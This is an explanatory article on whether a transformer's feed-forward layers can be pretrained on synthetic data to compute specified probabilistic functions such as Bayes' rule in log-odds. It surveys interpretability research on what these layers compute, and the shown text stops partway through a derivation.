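# Pretraining a transformer's feed-forward layers on synthetic data to carry out specified probabilistic functions

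## What is being proposed?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. In a standard block, the feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody decides beforehand what those weights will compute, so researchers have to work it out from the trained network, and mostly they manage it only in pieces.

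A developer would first choose a function simple enough to write down exactly, such as the rule for combining two pieces of evidence by Bayes' theorem, and train some of the feed-forward weights on synthetic examples until they carry it out. The main training on ordinary text would come afterward, so the rest of the model would develop around a part whose function the developer already knows. No one seems to have published an experiment that runs this whole sequence on a language model, so the evidence comes from work on the separate steps.

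### Inside a transformer block

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of d numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, d is 768. As the vector passes through the stack, each component takes a copy, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Beyond Self-Attention*, a close look at how one small language model works, includes a few lines of code in which a transformer block adds the output of attention to the vector x, then adds the output of the feed-forward network to the updated x.

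Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns a proportion to that position and each earlier one, then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. If the word "it" comes late in a sentence, attention can bring information about the noun "it" refers to into that position.

The feed-forward layer moves nothing. It applies the same small network to every position independently, a point that *Thinking Like Transformers* makes by treating this stage as arithmetic on each element of a sequence. For a vector x the layer computes

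y = W₂ a(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ is a matrix that expands the d numbers, usually to 4d of them, and W₂ is a matrix that brings them back to d. The vectors b₁ and b₂ hold constants. Between the two matrices, a is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself; the simplest common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. The 4d numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and the same formula written neuron by neuron is

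y = b₂ + Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ

where wᵢ is the i-th row of W₁, bᵢ the i-th entry of b₁ and vᵢ the i-th column of W₂. Each neuron measures how far x points in the direction wᵢ and adds a corresponding amount of vᵢ to the stream. Because the contributions simply add up, a developer could give fifty neurons a joint function and leave the other three thousand to ordinary training. From here on, "block" without "transformer" in front of it means a feed-forward layer, or a group of neurons within one, that is there to carry out one function.

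A block of this kind depends on the rest of the model in two ways. First, it has access to only one position, so attention must bring two pieces of evidence to that position before the block can combine them. Second, in the code just mentioned, a normalisation step rescales the vector before the feed-forward network receives it, so a number written into the stream can arrive at a different size, depending on the other values in the vector.

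The feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of the weights in a transformer block. Attention has 4d² weights in four d × d matrices: two for working out the proportions, one for the contents it mixes and one for writing the result. W₁ and W₂ have 4d² each, so the feed-forward layer has 8d² of the block's 12d² weights (the constants add only about 5d). In GPT-2 small, each block has 2.4 million weights for attention and 4.7 million for the feed-forward layer. The feed-forward share of the whole model is smaller, about 57 million of 124 million weights, because GPT-2 small also has some 39 million in its tables of token and position vectors. Many newer designs divide the weights differently.

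### Probabilistic functions

A specified function is an input–output rule that someone writes down before training. It is probabilistic if its inputs or outputs are probabilities.

Take a disease that affects 1 person in 100, and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the people who have it and 5% of those who do not. Someone tests positive. By Bayes' theorem the probability of disease is now

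(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The calculation takes a starting probability and two error rates and returns an updated probability, with exactly one right answer for every input. It can also be written using log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The starting probability of 0.01 has log-odds of about −4.6. The positive test is 18 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, and log 18 is about 2.9. Their sum is −1.7, the log-odds of 0.15. A second positive test, if its errors are independent of the first test's, adds another 2.9 and raises the probability to about 0.77.

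To combine two pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule, a block has to multiply and divide if its inputs are plain probabilities, but add if they are log-odds. The residual stream already performs addition. The specification therefore has to include both the function and the encoding, which is the set of directions and the scale used to represent each quantity in the residual stream.

Probabilistic functions are a natural first choice for two reasons. A short program can generate any number of examples with exactly correct answers, and language models already produce probabilities as their final output. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) describes how the network projects its last vector onto the vocabulary and a function called softmax converts the resulting scores into a probability distribution. Softmax is a fixed probabilistic function that engineers built into the network.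 The proposal would put more such functions deeper inside, where everything is currently learned.

### Where the idea comes from

The nearest thing to an origin is *Hacking the Transformer Prior*, a short note by Alex Ray, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and posts on the Alignment Forum as A Ray. The note probably dates from 2022, because the forum's running list, *All of A Ray's Comments + Replies*, lists it near a post in which Ray mentions ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts in a language model.

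The "prior" of the title is what a network tends to learn because of its architecture and starting weights, before it sees any data. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* kept a transformer's internal weights at their random initial values and trained only the embedding layers, which translate between tokens and vectors. Training could then only find input–output mappings that the random network already contained, up to the choice of encoding, yet these networks could still perform algorithmic tasks. If random weights are already this useful, deliberately chosen weights could plausibly be more useful.

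Ray writes better code with a good library of small utility functions, and argues by analogy that a network might learn better, or more intelligibly, if it started with some. The plan is to write a few such functions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, or in something similar. The researcher would initialize a small fraction of a language model's weights from these functions and the rest in the normal way, then train the model. The researcher would study how the model comes to use the functions and, unless they are frozen, how they change, then use the findings to write new functions by hand for the next model. Ray imagines repeating this until the network consists entirely of human-written functions, and calls the result an "Ontologically Transparent Machine".

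The note's example is the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, it predicts B. The note doesn't mention feed-forward layers or probabilities, so training feed-forward blocks to carry out probabilistic functions is a variant of Ray's plan. The variant is more convenient because a developer can train and test a feed-forward block on its own. The block maps one vector to another, whereas an attention circuit works across positions and often across layers.

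Ray hopes this pretraining will make models more legible. In a separate post, Ray compares research strategies by what happens to people's understanding of a system as its capabilities grow. With some strategies, people give up that understanding permanently. In much current alignment research, they give it up and then try to regain it through interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. Ray prefers systems that start legible and stay legible, and thinks too few people work on them.

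Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed with that post. He argued that a capable system needs an enormous model of the world, down to facts like the usual colour of tyres, and that this model will almost certainly be learned and unlabelled. He added that some of its concepts may have no human equivalent, since people want these systems to have ideas that nobody has had before. Ray conceded that requiring legible reasoning would greatly reduce capability, but held that a compact model of the world is possible, such as one that knows little and can look things up. Byrnes answered that a learning algorithm may be compact while what it learns is huge, and gave the human brain and GPT-3 as examples.

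Byrnes has the stronger argument about the fully human-written network. His objection is much weaker against the first step, in which a small part of the model starts from known functions, because Bayes' rule takes one line and contains no facts about tyres. But the objection does show a limit on what we can learn from such a block. The block can combine two numbers correctly while the rest of the network, which is learned, determines which numbers it receives, and most of what we want to understand about a judgement may lie in how those numbers are chosen.

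Even if the large hope fails, a model with a known block inside it would have a more modest use in interpretability competitions. Ray also suggested that organisers hide something specific inside a model and award prizes to whoever finds it, because newcomers to interpretability easily mistake noise for a signal and cannot be sure that what they are looking for is there at all. Ray remarked that most existing ways of planting something in a model make it slightly worse, whereas a useful block would not.

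### Four versions of the proposal

Read most literally, Ray's note proposes setting the weights by hand. People have done this for entire small transformers. MadHatter's *Teaser*, a forum post about roughly a year and a half of spare-time work, reports crude English-to-French translation on a collection of about 150 sentences, along with a grammar checker and a sentiment classifier on similarly small collections. MadHatter set all the weights by inspection, without gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes an evening spent assigning every weight of a model that continues a simple sequence. Compilers can do some of this work. Tracr turns RASP programs into weights, and *ALTA* introduces a compiler that needs far fewer neurons for some programs. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*,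 which builds a standard cryptographic function into a transformer, describes running into numerical instability in Tracr and going back to placing the weights manually.

MadHatter's follow-up, *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, ultimately aims to match a conventionally trained transformer of similar size, with a guessed effort of several person-years. The present proposal requires far less work because it fixes only a small part of the network, but a warning from one of MadHatter's commenters still applies. The commenter hand-coded a network to solve a gridworld, a simple navigation task, and then trained a network on the same task by gradient descent. Both networks chose the right actions, but they used very different algorithms. The hand-coded network often gave the best action only a slightly higher score than its competitors, which was enough to select it, while the training objective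 rewarded larger gaps. So even when a hand-made block is correct, the objective used in further training can reward changing it.

In the second version, the developer trains the block alone on sampled input–output pairs. Suppose the block should read two numbers p and q from the directions u₁ and u₂ of the residual stream and write f(p, q) in the direction v. A program draws random values for p and q, adds a random vector r to stand in for whatever else the stream may contain, and adjusts the weights of the block F to make the average of

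‖F(p u₁ + q u₂ + r) − f(p, q) v‖²

as small as possible. This is ordinary curve fitting and needs no skill at writing weights. It yields an approximation, good over the range of values the program sampled and with no guarantee beyond it. The developer must also choose u₁, u₂ and v before the rest of the model exists.

A third approach avoids that choice by training a whole model on constructed tasks and keeping its feed-forward weights for a new model. The attention and feed-forward layers learn together, so training determines the encoding. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) gives some reason to think the parts are separable. It trained small transformers on sequences from formal languages and simple algorithms, and found that combining the attention layers of one model with the feed-forward layers of another gave a better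 starting point for several algorithmic skills. However, the developer specifies only the task, not which part of the solution each feed-forward layer carries out. The transferred weights may be useful without anyone knowing what they compute, in which case the method no longer serves its original purpose.

Finally, the developer can constrain a block during the main training. One way is to add a penalty to the usual training objective:

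total loss = loss on text + λ × (average squared gap between the block's output and the specified function)

A larger λ keeps the block closer to its function, even where departing from it would improve the predictions. Freezing the block's weights is the limiting case. The constraint can be used to train a block from random weights or to preserve the function of one that another of these methods has already prepared.

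### Three claims to keep apart

All these versions depend on three claims, and each could be true even if the next is false. The first is that a developer can train the feed-forward block to compute the specified function. This is the easiest to test, because the developer can run the block on inputs that were not in its training data and compare its outputs with the function's.

Another is that the block keeps its function through the main training. The same comparison, repeated afterwards, shows whether the block still computes what it did before. If the developer froze the block's weights, it must, so the result means little, because the rest of the network has kept changing. The direction that used to carry the log-odds of one hypothesis may now carry something unrelated, in which case the block still adds its inputs correctly, but they no longer represent what its specification assumes.

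The last and most ambitious claim is that knowing the function explains something about the model's behaviour. Two basic tools can help test this. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input. If a probe can recover the updated probability just after the block, the information is present there, though the network may not use it. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a blank or average value, and measuring how much worse the model performs. If predictions get worse, the model was relying on the block, perhaps for something other than its specified function.

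Even a block that passed every such test would be a small part of the model. GPT-2 small has 12 transformer layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total, so a fifty-neuron block would make up 0.14% of them. How much the block explains depends on how many of the model's judgements rely on it, and the developer cannot control that number by specifying the function well.

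## What do the feed-forward layers of ordinary trained models compute?

A fifty-neuron block would leave more than 36,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small to ordinary training. A developer who wants to specify functions in advance needs to know what neurons compute after ordinary training, because the specified functions would replace those computations or have to work alongside them.

### Neurons as stored patterns

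Later work on these layers often starts from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which pointed out that the feed-forward formula has nearly the same form as a key-value memory. Such a memory compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values attached to them. In y = b₂ + Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ, each wᵢ is a key and each vᵢ is its value. A standard memory uses softmax to make the proportions in its mixture sum to one. The feed-forward layer does not, so one neuron can become active without reducing the contribution of any other.

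To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 stretches of training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one such pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to writing about television shows. Word-level patterns like the first dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics became more common in higher layers.

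The values are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each vᵢ by the matrix that turns the model's last vector into word scores, applied softmax, and checked whether the top word matched the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Matches were more common among neurons whose values strongly favoured one word. For 46 of the 100 most confident values, the top word was correct for at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use a different encoding from the output, in which case this test would not show what their values mean.

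Adding up values also has a probabilistic interpretation. If we ignore the final normalisation and the constant b₂, the effect of one layer on the model's prediction is

p(word) ∝ exp(s_word) × Πᵢ exp(mᵢ vᵢ·e_word)

where s_word is the score the word would have had without the layer, mᵢ is the activation of neuron i and e_word is the vector the model uses to score that word. Each neuron multiplies the probability of every word by some factor, and softmax rescales the results to sum to one. Bayes' rule has the same form. An ordinary feed-forward layer therefore already combines evidence about the next word by adding log-scores, but nothing in the architecture makes the amounts correct. If two neurons respond to the same clue, the model counts it twice unless training reduces their contributions.

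A list of labelled neurons would still not explain the layer. On 4,000 passages from outside the training set, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. The labels also describe only the text that activates a neuron most strongly, and a neuron may contribute to many predictions when it is less active.

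### Common associations and a reusable relation

One thing such a memory could store is a table of which token tends to follow which. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* describes a construction by Alberto Bietti and colleagues that puts this table in a single matrix, which takes the place of the feed-forward layer. As *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives it, the matrix is

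W = Σ_v Σ_u log π(u|v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ

Here π(u|v) is the probability that token u follows token v, w_E(v) is the vector that represents v at the input, and w_U(u) is the vector used to score u at the output. Suppose these vectors are nearly orthogonal, so that the dot product of any two different ones is close to zero. Multiplying W by w_E(v) then removes every term except those for v and leaves Σ_u log π(u|v) w_U(u). If the output vectors have length one, the model scores each token u at about log π(u|v), and softmax turns the scores back into the original probabilities. This is a specified probabilistic function, but it requires a large table of frequencies, unlike Bayes' rule, which can be written in one line.

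Training seems to push feed-forward layers toward tables of this kind. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a synthetic task in which some predictions depend on both general frequencies and information given in the context. The feed-forward layers tended to learn simple associations such as bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), while attention concentrated on reasoning from the context. Through theoretical analysis, they identify noise in the gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight during training) as a key reason for the split. They also removed components from Pythia, a family of open language models, and found similar differences on simple reasoning tasks. A developer who wants a feed-forward block to combine two pieces of evidence from the current text is therefore giving it work close to what attention did in these experiments.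 The block would only do the arithmetic after attention had brought the evidence together, but training may not favour that division.

Feed-forward layers can also learn something more general than a list of pairs. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, recalls capital cities. They applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after every layer to see what word the model would predict if it stopped there. For a question about the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18. The feed-forward update in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", which remained the top word in the later layers.

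Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that this update had added and tested it on a text unrelated to capitals. The text repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before "China" was due again. When they replaced the later feed-forward updates with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across 248 countries and territories, making this replacement in layers 18 to 23 moved the correct capital from roughly 10th place to 3rd and made it the top prediction 21.3% of the time. A vector obtained in the same way from a capitalisation task put the correct word first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense of verbs did so in 7.8%.

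The operation adds the same vector whatever the country, so that vector cannot contain a list of capitals. The pairs must be present in how the model arranges its vectors for countries and cities, so that a similar step leads from many countries to their capitals. The step had no real effect in about 37% of the country cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak associations for countries that were rare in the model's training data. In a larger model, GPT-J, they reproduced the capitalisation result strongly but found weaker effects for capital cities and past tenses. The experiment shows what the feed-forward layer adds when the model is answering a question about capitals, but not how the layer's weights detect that the text calls for a capital.

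Merullo and colleagues also tested when models need their feed-forward layers, using pairs of prompts that differ by one character. The model has to name the colour of an object after seeing one worked example. If the example answer is "silver", the model can copy the colour from the text, but if it is "Silver", the model has to capitalise the colour. They removed BLOOM's top 24 feed-forward layers, which hold 39 billion of the model's 176 billion weights. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the version that needed a capital letter.

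### Replacing the layer with simpler parts

Individual neurons may be the wrong units for explaining a layer, since many act at once and a single neuron can respond to several patterns. Researchers have therefore tried to rewrite the layer in units of their own. A transcoder is a second, usually much wider network that learns to imitate a feed-forward layer. It receives the same input x and produces

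ŷ = c + Σⱼ zⱼ(x) dⱼ

where c is a constant vector and only a few of the activations zⱼ may differ from zero for any one input. Training makes the average of ‖y − ŷ‖² as small as possible, where y is the real layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit can contribute to the outputs of several layers, which lets one unit represent something that the original model does in stages. Researchers then describe each unit by the text that activates it and trace how the units affect one another.

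A transcoder never imitates a layer exactly, and the error matters because none of the transcoder's units accounts for it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders of both kinds on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and replaced all four feed-forward layers at once, which made the model's predictions worse. Allowing fewer active units makes a transcoder's explanation simpler but less accurate. To show how large such errors can be, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result for sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating a layer. With a 16-million-unit autoencoder inserted at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

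The units a transcoder finds also depend on how many the researcher allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number from about 4,000 to about 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all of them in both cases, and a further check showed that the larger transcoders split broad units into narrower ones. A count of the functions in a layer therefore partly reflects the size of the transcoder. The added components may not make the layer much easier to interpret either, if *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is right.

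Probabilistic functions can also be hard to recognize in a transcoder, which describes a layer as a sum of a few units, each tied to some range of inputs. A smooth function of two numbers, such as a Bayesian update, could appear as dozens of units that each cover one region of the inputs. A researcher who labelled them one at a time might never notice that they formed a single rule.

Parameter decomposition avoids imitation and splits up the model's own weights. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues writes each weight matrix as a sum

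W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

in which every piece reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c. Training looks for pieces such that each token needs only a few, and such that switching off the others, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the model's output almost unchanged. To enforce this, an optimiser searches during training for the combinations that would do the most damage. Without that requirement, the method could cheat by inventing a separate piece for every text, which would reproduce the model's answers and explain nothing. The decomposition ended up using about 10,000 pieces, of which an average token position needed 205. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use hardly changed, so this count seems to say something about the model.

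The pieces still leave out a good deal of what the model computes. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text (lower is better), and the decomposed version reaches 2.72 with every piece switched on. With only the pieces that the method marks as needed for each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The requirement that the other pieces can be switched off without changing the predictions is also met only loosely. A 20-step search finds combinations that change the predictions moderately, by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. A 320-step search raises that to 40, so removing the wrong set of supposedly unneeded pieces can wreck the output.

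Some pieces of feed-forward layers have clear roles. In one text containing an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece of a feed-forward layer lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing marks, so the two pieces apparently help choose the type of bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, changing its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. They also say they chose a favourable case.

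What this method cannot yet recover is the function that joins the pieces. Each piece is linear, whereas a feed-forward layer gets its power from the nonlinearity between its two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace how strongly one piece influences another, but they note that this does not give the functional relationship between them. Anyone asking whether a layer multiplies two probabilities or merely responds to both needs exactly that relationship. (Bilinear layers, which replace the usual nonlinearity with a product, make it possible to read such relationships from the weights.)

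Another obstacle is that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of compute, as Vigouroux and Sharkey say in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They propose recovering only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one catch-all component. That would suit a developer who wants to inspect the parts of a model around one known block. Making the whole model simpler from the start helps only partly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined a transformer in which most weights are zero and found that 12% to 31% of the weights had a single short description of what they were for.

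### Programs recovered from small models

Researchers can sometimes recover the whole computation of a small model trained for a single task. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a trained transformer into a program in D-RASP, a dialect of the RASP language described earlier. An exact translation exists if the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones without changing its behaviour, but it needs a separate variable for every path through the network. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation has 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes whatever does not affect the output, which leaves three lines.

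The method represents a feed-forward layer as an operation on the variables available at one position. Where possible, it splits this operation into a sum of functions with one input each, which are easier to understand. Bayes' rule can be split this way in log-odds but not in plain probabilities. The method then replaces each function, where possible, with a ready-made one from a library, such as a "hardening" function that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 everywhere else. If nothing in the library fits, the researchers feed in sample inputs and look at which outputs the operation promotes.

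Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that matters for the task. They trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. Success depended on whether a model could handle the longer inputs:

| Type of task | Models handled longer inputs | Decompiled among these | Models failed on longer inputs | Decompiled among these |
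|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The recovered feed-forward operations look much more like library functions than like stored phrases. For example, one model learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets ("a" opens, "b" closes), with at most four open at once. Attention averages over the text so far to produce the relative frequencies of "a", "b" and a marker that appears once at the start. The feed-forward layer compares these frequencies and allows "b" if there have been more a's than b's, the end of the string if the two are equal, and another "a" if the difference is less than four times the marker's frequency. Because the marker occurs exactly once, its frequency is the amount that one symbol contributes, so the layer can apply the limit of four without having the string's length as an input.

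In a model that sorts numbers, attention mixes the numbers larger than the current one, giving most weight to the smallest of them. The feed-forward layer then turns this mixture into a single choice. When no larger number is left, attention spreads evenly, and the feed-forward layer converts that into the signal to stop.

Other models solved their tasks without using the feed-forward layers in this way. The three-line program for the most frequent character has no feed-forward operation. Huang and colleagues recovered two programs for copying strings in which every adjacent pair of symbols is unique. One uses a feed-forward operation to assemble patterns of three tokens, and the other uses only attention. Training may therefore find a solution that bypasses a feed-forward block even when the block could do part of the task, so a developer who installs such a block cannot count on the rest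 of the model using it.

These models had few or no facts to store, which limits what we can learn from them about language models. Huang and colleagues think an entire language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They think language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this.

### How much could a library of general functions cover?

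If most feed-forward capacity stores particular associations, a library of probabilistic functions would account for very little of it. This is a serious objection, given the sizes involved. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so a full table of which token follows which would have about 2.5 billion entries. The model has only about 28 million weights outside its token vectors, and it has to compress that table along with everything else it learns. No set of one-line rules generates such a table, because its entries depend on facts about English and the world.

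The labels that Geva and colleagues collected are good evidence that feed-forward neurons respond to recognisable text, but they give the objection little support because they are weak evidence that the neurons do nothing more general. The students found a pattern for every sampled neuron, but finding patterns in text was their task. A neuron that took part in some general calculation would also have had 25 strongest examples, and the students would probably have found something that three of them had in common.

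In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Gerber (2025) measured how much feed-forward layers contribute by training models without them. A standard model with 323 million weights reached a loss of 3.00 on Wikipedia text. A model without feed-forward matrices, widened to about the same number of weights, reached 3.33. Halving the number of neurons in the feed-forward layers removed about 100 million weights and raised the loss by 0.06. These results would fit a store in which many entries are rarely needed, but they would fit equally well with a model that was larger than its training data required. Gerber trained each version only once on each dataset.

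A defender of the proposal can reply that a function's share of the weights is a poor guide to its importance. An operation that many predictions share matters nearly all the time, whereas a stored fact about one footballer matters when that footballer comes up. Bushnaq and colleagues found an example in attention. Their decomposition has about 10,000 pieces, including a pair in the second layer that helps direct attention to recent tokens. The model needs one of the pair at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%, and removing the first sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

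The evidence for feed-forward layers is thinner. The best example is the capital-city vector, which a single update supplies for many countries, though it works unevenly and only for one narrow kind of question. The damage to BLOOM shows that models need feed-forward layers to transform a word they have read, but removing 24 layers destroys both shared operations and stored associations, so we cannot tell which were responsible. A more direct test would count how often a model needs each piece of its feed-forward layers, remove the most widely used pieces and work out what they calculate. Experiments that start a new language model from feed-forward weights trained on rule-generated data instead test whether general operations help a model that must also learn associations.

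None of the studies above looked for a feed-forward operation that combines probabilities. Such an operation might be less common than the reply assumes, because the residual stream and the final softmax already combine evidence about the next word by adding log-scores. A dedicated block would be useful mainly for uncertainty about something else, such as whether a speaker is joking or which of two people a pronoun refers to, where the model needs the updated probability before it can choose a word.

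## Which probabilistic functions can a feed-forward layer compute?

Suppose a model has two clues about whether a speaker is joking. The first clue alone would make a joke 80% likely, and the second alone 70%. If the model began with even odds and the clues are independent, Bayes' rule combines them into

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.903

The answer is higher than either input because both clues point the same way.

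The same two numbers need different arithmetic if they mean something else. If 0.8 and 0.7 are the probabilities of two independent events, both occur with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. They could instead be the probabilities that each of two faults, acting independently, sets off an alarm. With both faults present, the alarm stays silent only if neither triggers it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so it sounds with probability 0.94. Statisticians call this rule noisy-OR. The specification of a block therefore has to state what its inputs represent.

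### Evidence adds in log-odds

The odds of a probability p are p/(1−p), and Bayes' rule multiplies them by a factor for each independent clue. Even odds are 1. The first clue moved them to 0.8/0.2 = 4, so its factor is 4, and the second clue's factor is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Together they give odds of 9.33, which is a probability of 9.33/10.33 ≈ 0.903. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as in the disease example:

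log(0.8/0.2) + log(0.7/0.3) = 1.3863 + 0.8473 = 2.2336

The sigmoid function, σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), converts log-odds L back into a probability, and σ(2.2336) is again 0.903. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good added up evidence as log-odds to break the Enigma cipher. A clue that leaves the probability at 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't change the total, and equally strong clues on opposite sides cancel.

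The sum is correct only when the starting probability is 0.5. If each input already includes a shared starting probability π, the block has to subtract the log-odds of π once, or it will count π twice. For example, if π is 0.7, the second clue, which leaves the probability at 0.7, carries no information, and the right answer is 0.8. A block built for a starting probability of 0.5 would return 0.903. The developer must either fix π in the specification or give it to the block as a third input, which adds one more log-odds term to the sum.

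Adding two log-odds needs no nonlinearity, so a feed-forward layer has to cancel the effect of the activation function between its two matrices. It can do this with two neurons. One receives the sum of the log-odds, the other receives its negative, and the output matrix subtracts the second neuron's result from the first's. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this gives the exact sum because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z. The same cancellation is exact for GELU, the smoother activation in GPT-2. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for setting a transformer's weights by hand, uses four neurons for addition, one pair for each input. No neurons are needed if two earlier components write their log-odds in the same direction of the residual stream, which already sums them.

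Each of the three functions becomes a sum in some encoding, but the encodings differ:

| Function | Answer for 0.8 and 0.7 | Arithmetic on plain probabilities | Encoding in which it is a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined evidence, even starting odds | 0.903 | Two products and a division | log(p/(1−p)) |
| Both events occur | 0.56 | One product | log p |
| Noisy-OR | 0.94 | One product and some additions | log(1−p) |

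To let several blocks pass results to one another, a developer must therefore either convert between encodings along the way or use a single encoding in which some of the functions are hard to compute.

### Products from squares

With plain probabilities, all three functions require the product of two inputs. An ordinary feed-forward layer applies its activation function to weighted sums of its inputs and never multiplies one input by another. But squares of weighted sums are enough, because

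p·q = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4

For 0.8 and 0.7 this is (2.25 − 0.01)/4 = 0.56. Two neurons that squared their inputs would compute any product exactly.

A bilinear layer can multiply two probabilities, p and q, with one neuron. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines this layer as the componentwise product of two linear functions of the input, (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). If a neuron's two linear functions output p and q, its activation is pq. For noisy-OR, they output 1 − p and 1 − q, and the layer subtracts their product from 1.

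*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that a bilinear layer's output is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features, which makes its weights readable. A developer could check that a block multiplies only the two intended directions. The loss in performance seems small. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call bilinear layers competitive, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that they outperform ReLU and GELU and do slightly worse than SwiGLU. The same paper gives evidence that a little fine-tuning can convert a pretrained model to bilinear layers.

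SwiGLU, the most common gated design in current language models according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users, is nearly bilinear. It passes one of the two readings through a function called SiLU before multiplying:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g·σ(g)

Here g is the gate reading and u is the other reading. Like ReLU and GELU, SiLU has the symmetry SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g, so two SwiGLU neurons can compute the product pq exactly. Both neurons have u = q, while one has g = p and the other has g = −p. The output matrix subtracts the second activation from the first, which leaves pq. In many current models, a developer could therefore write products into the feed-forward layer with no error except rounding.

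GPT-2 and other models with ordinary GELU layers have no such shortcut. Near zero, GELU(z) is close to z/2 + z²/√(2π), so a combination of neurons can isolate the square. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) used this to derive

pq ≈ √(π/2) × (GELU(p + q) − GELU(p) − GELU(q))

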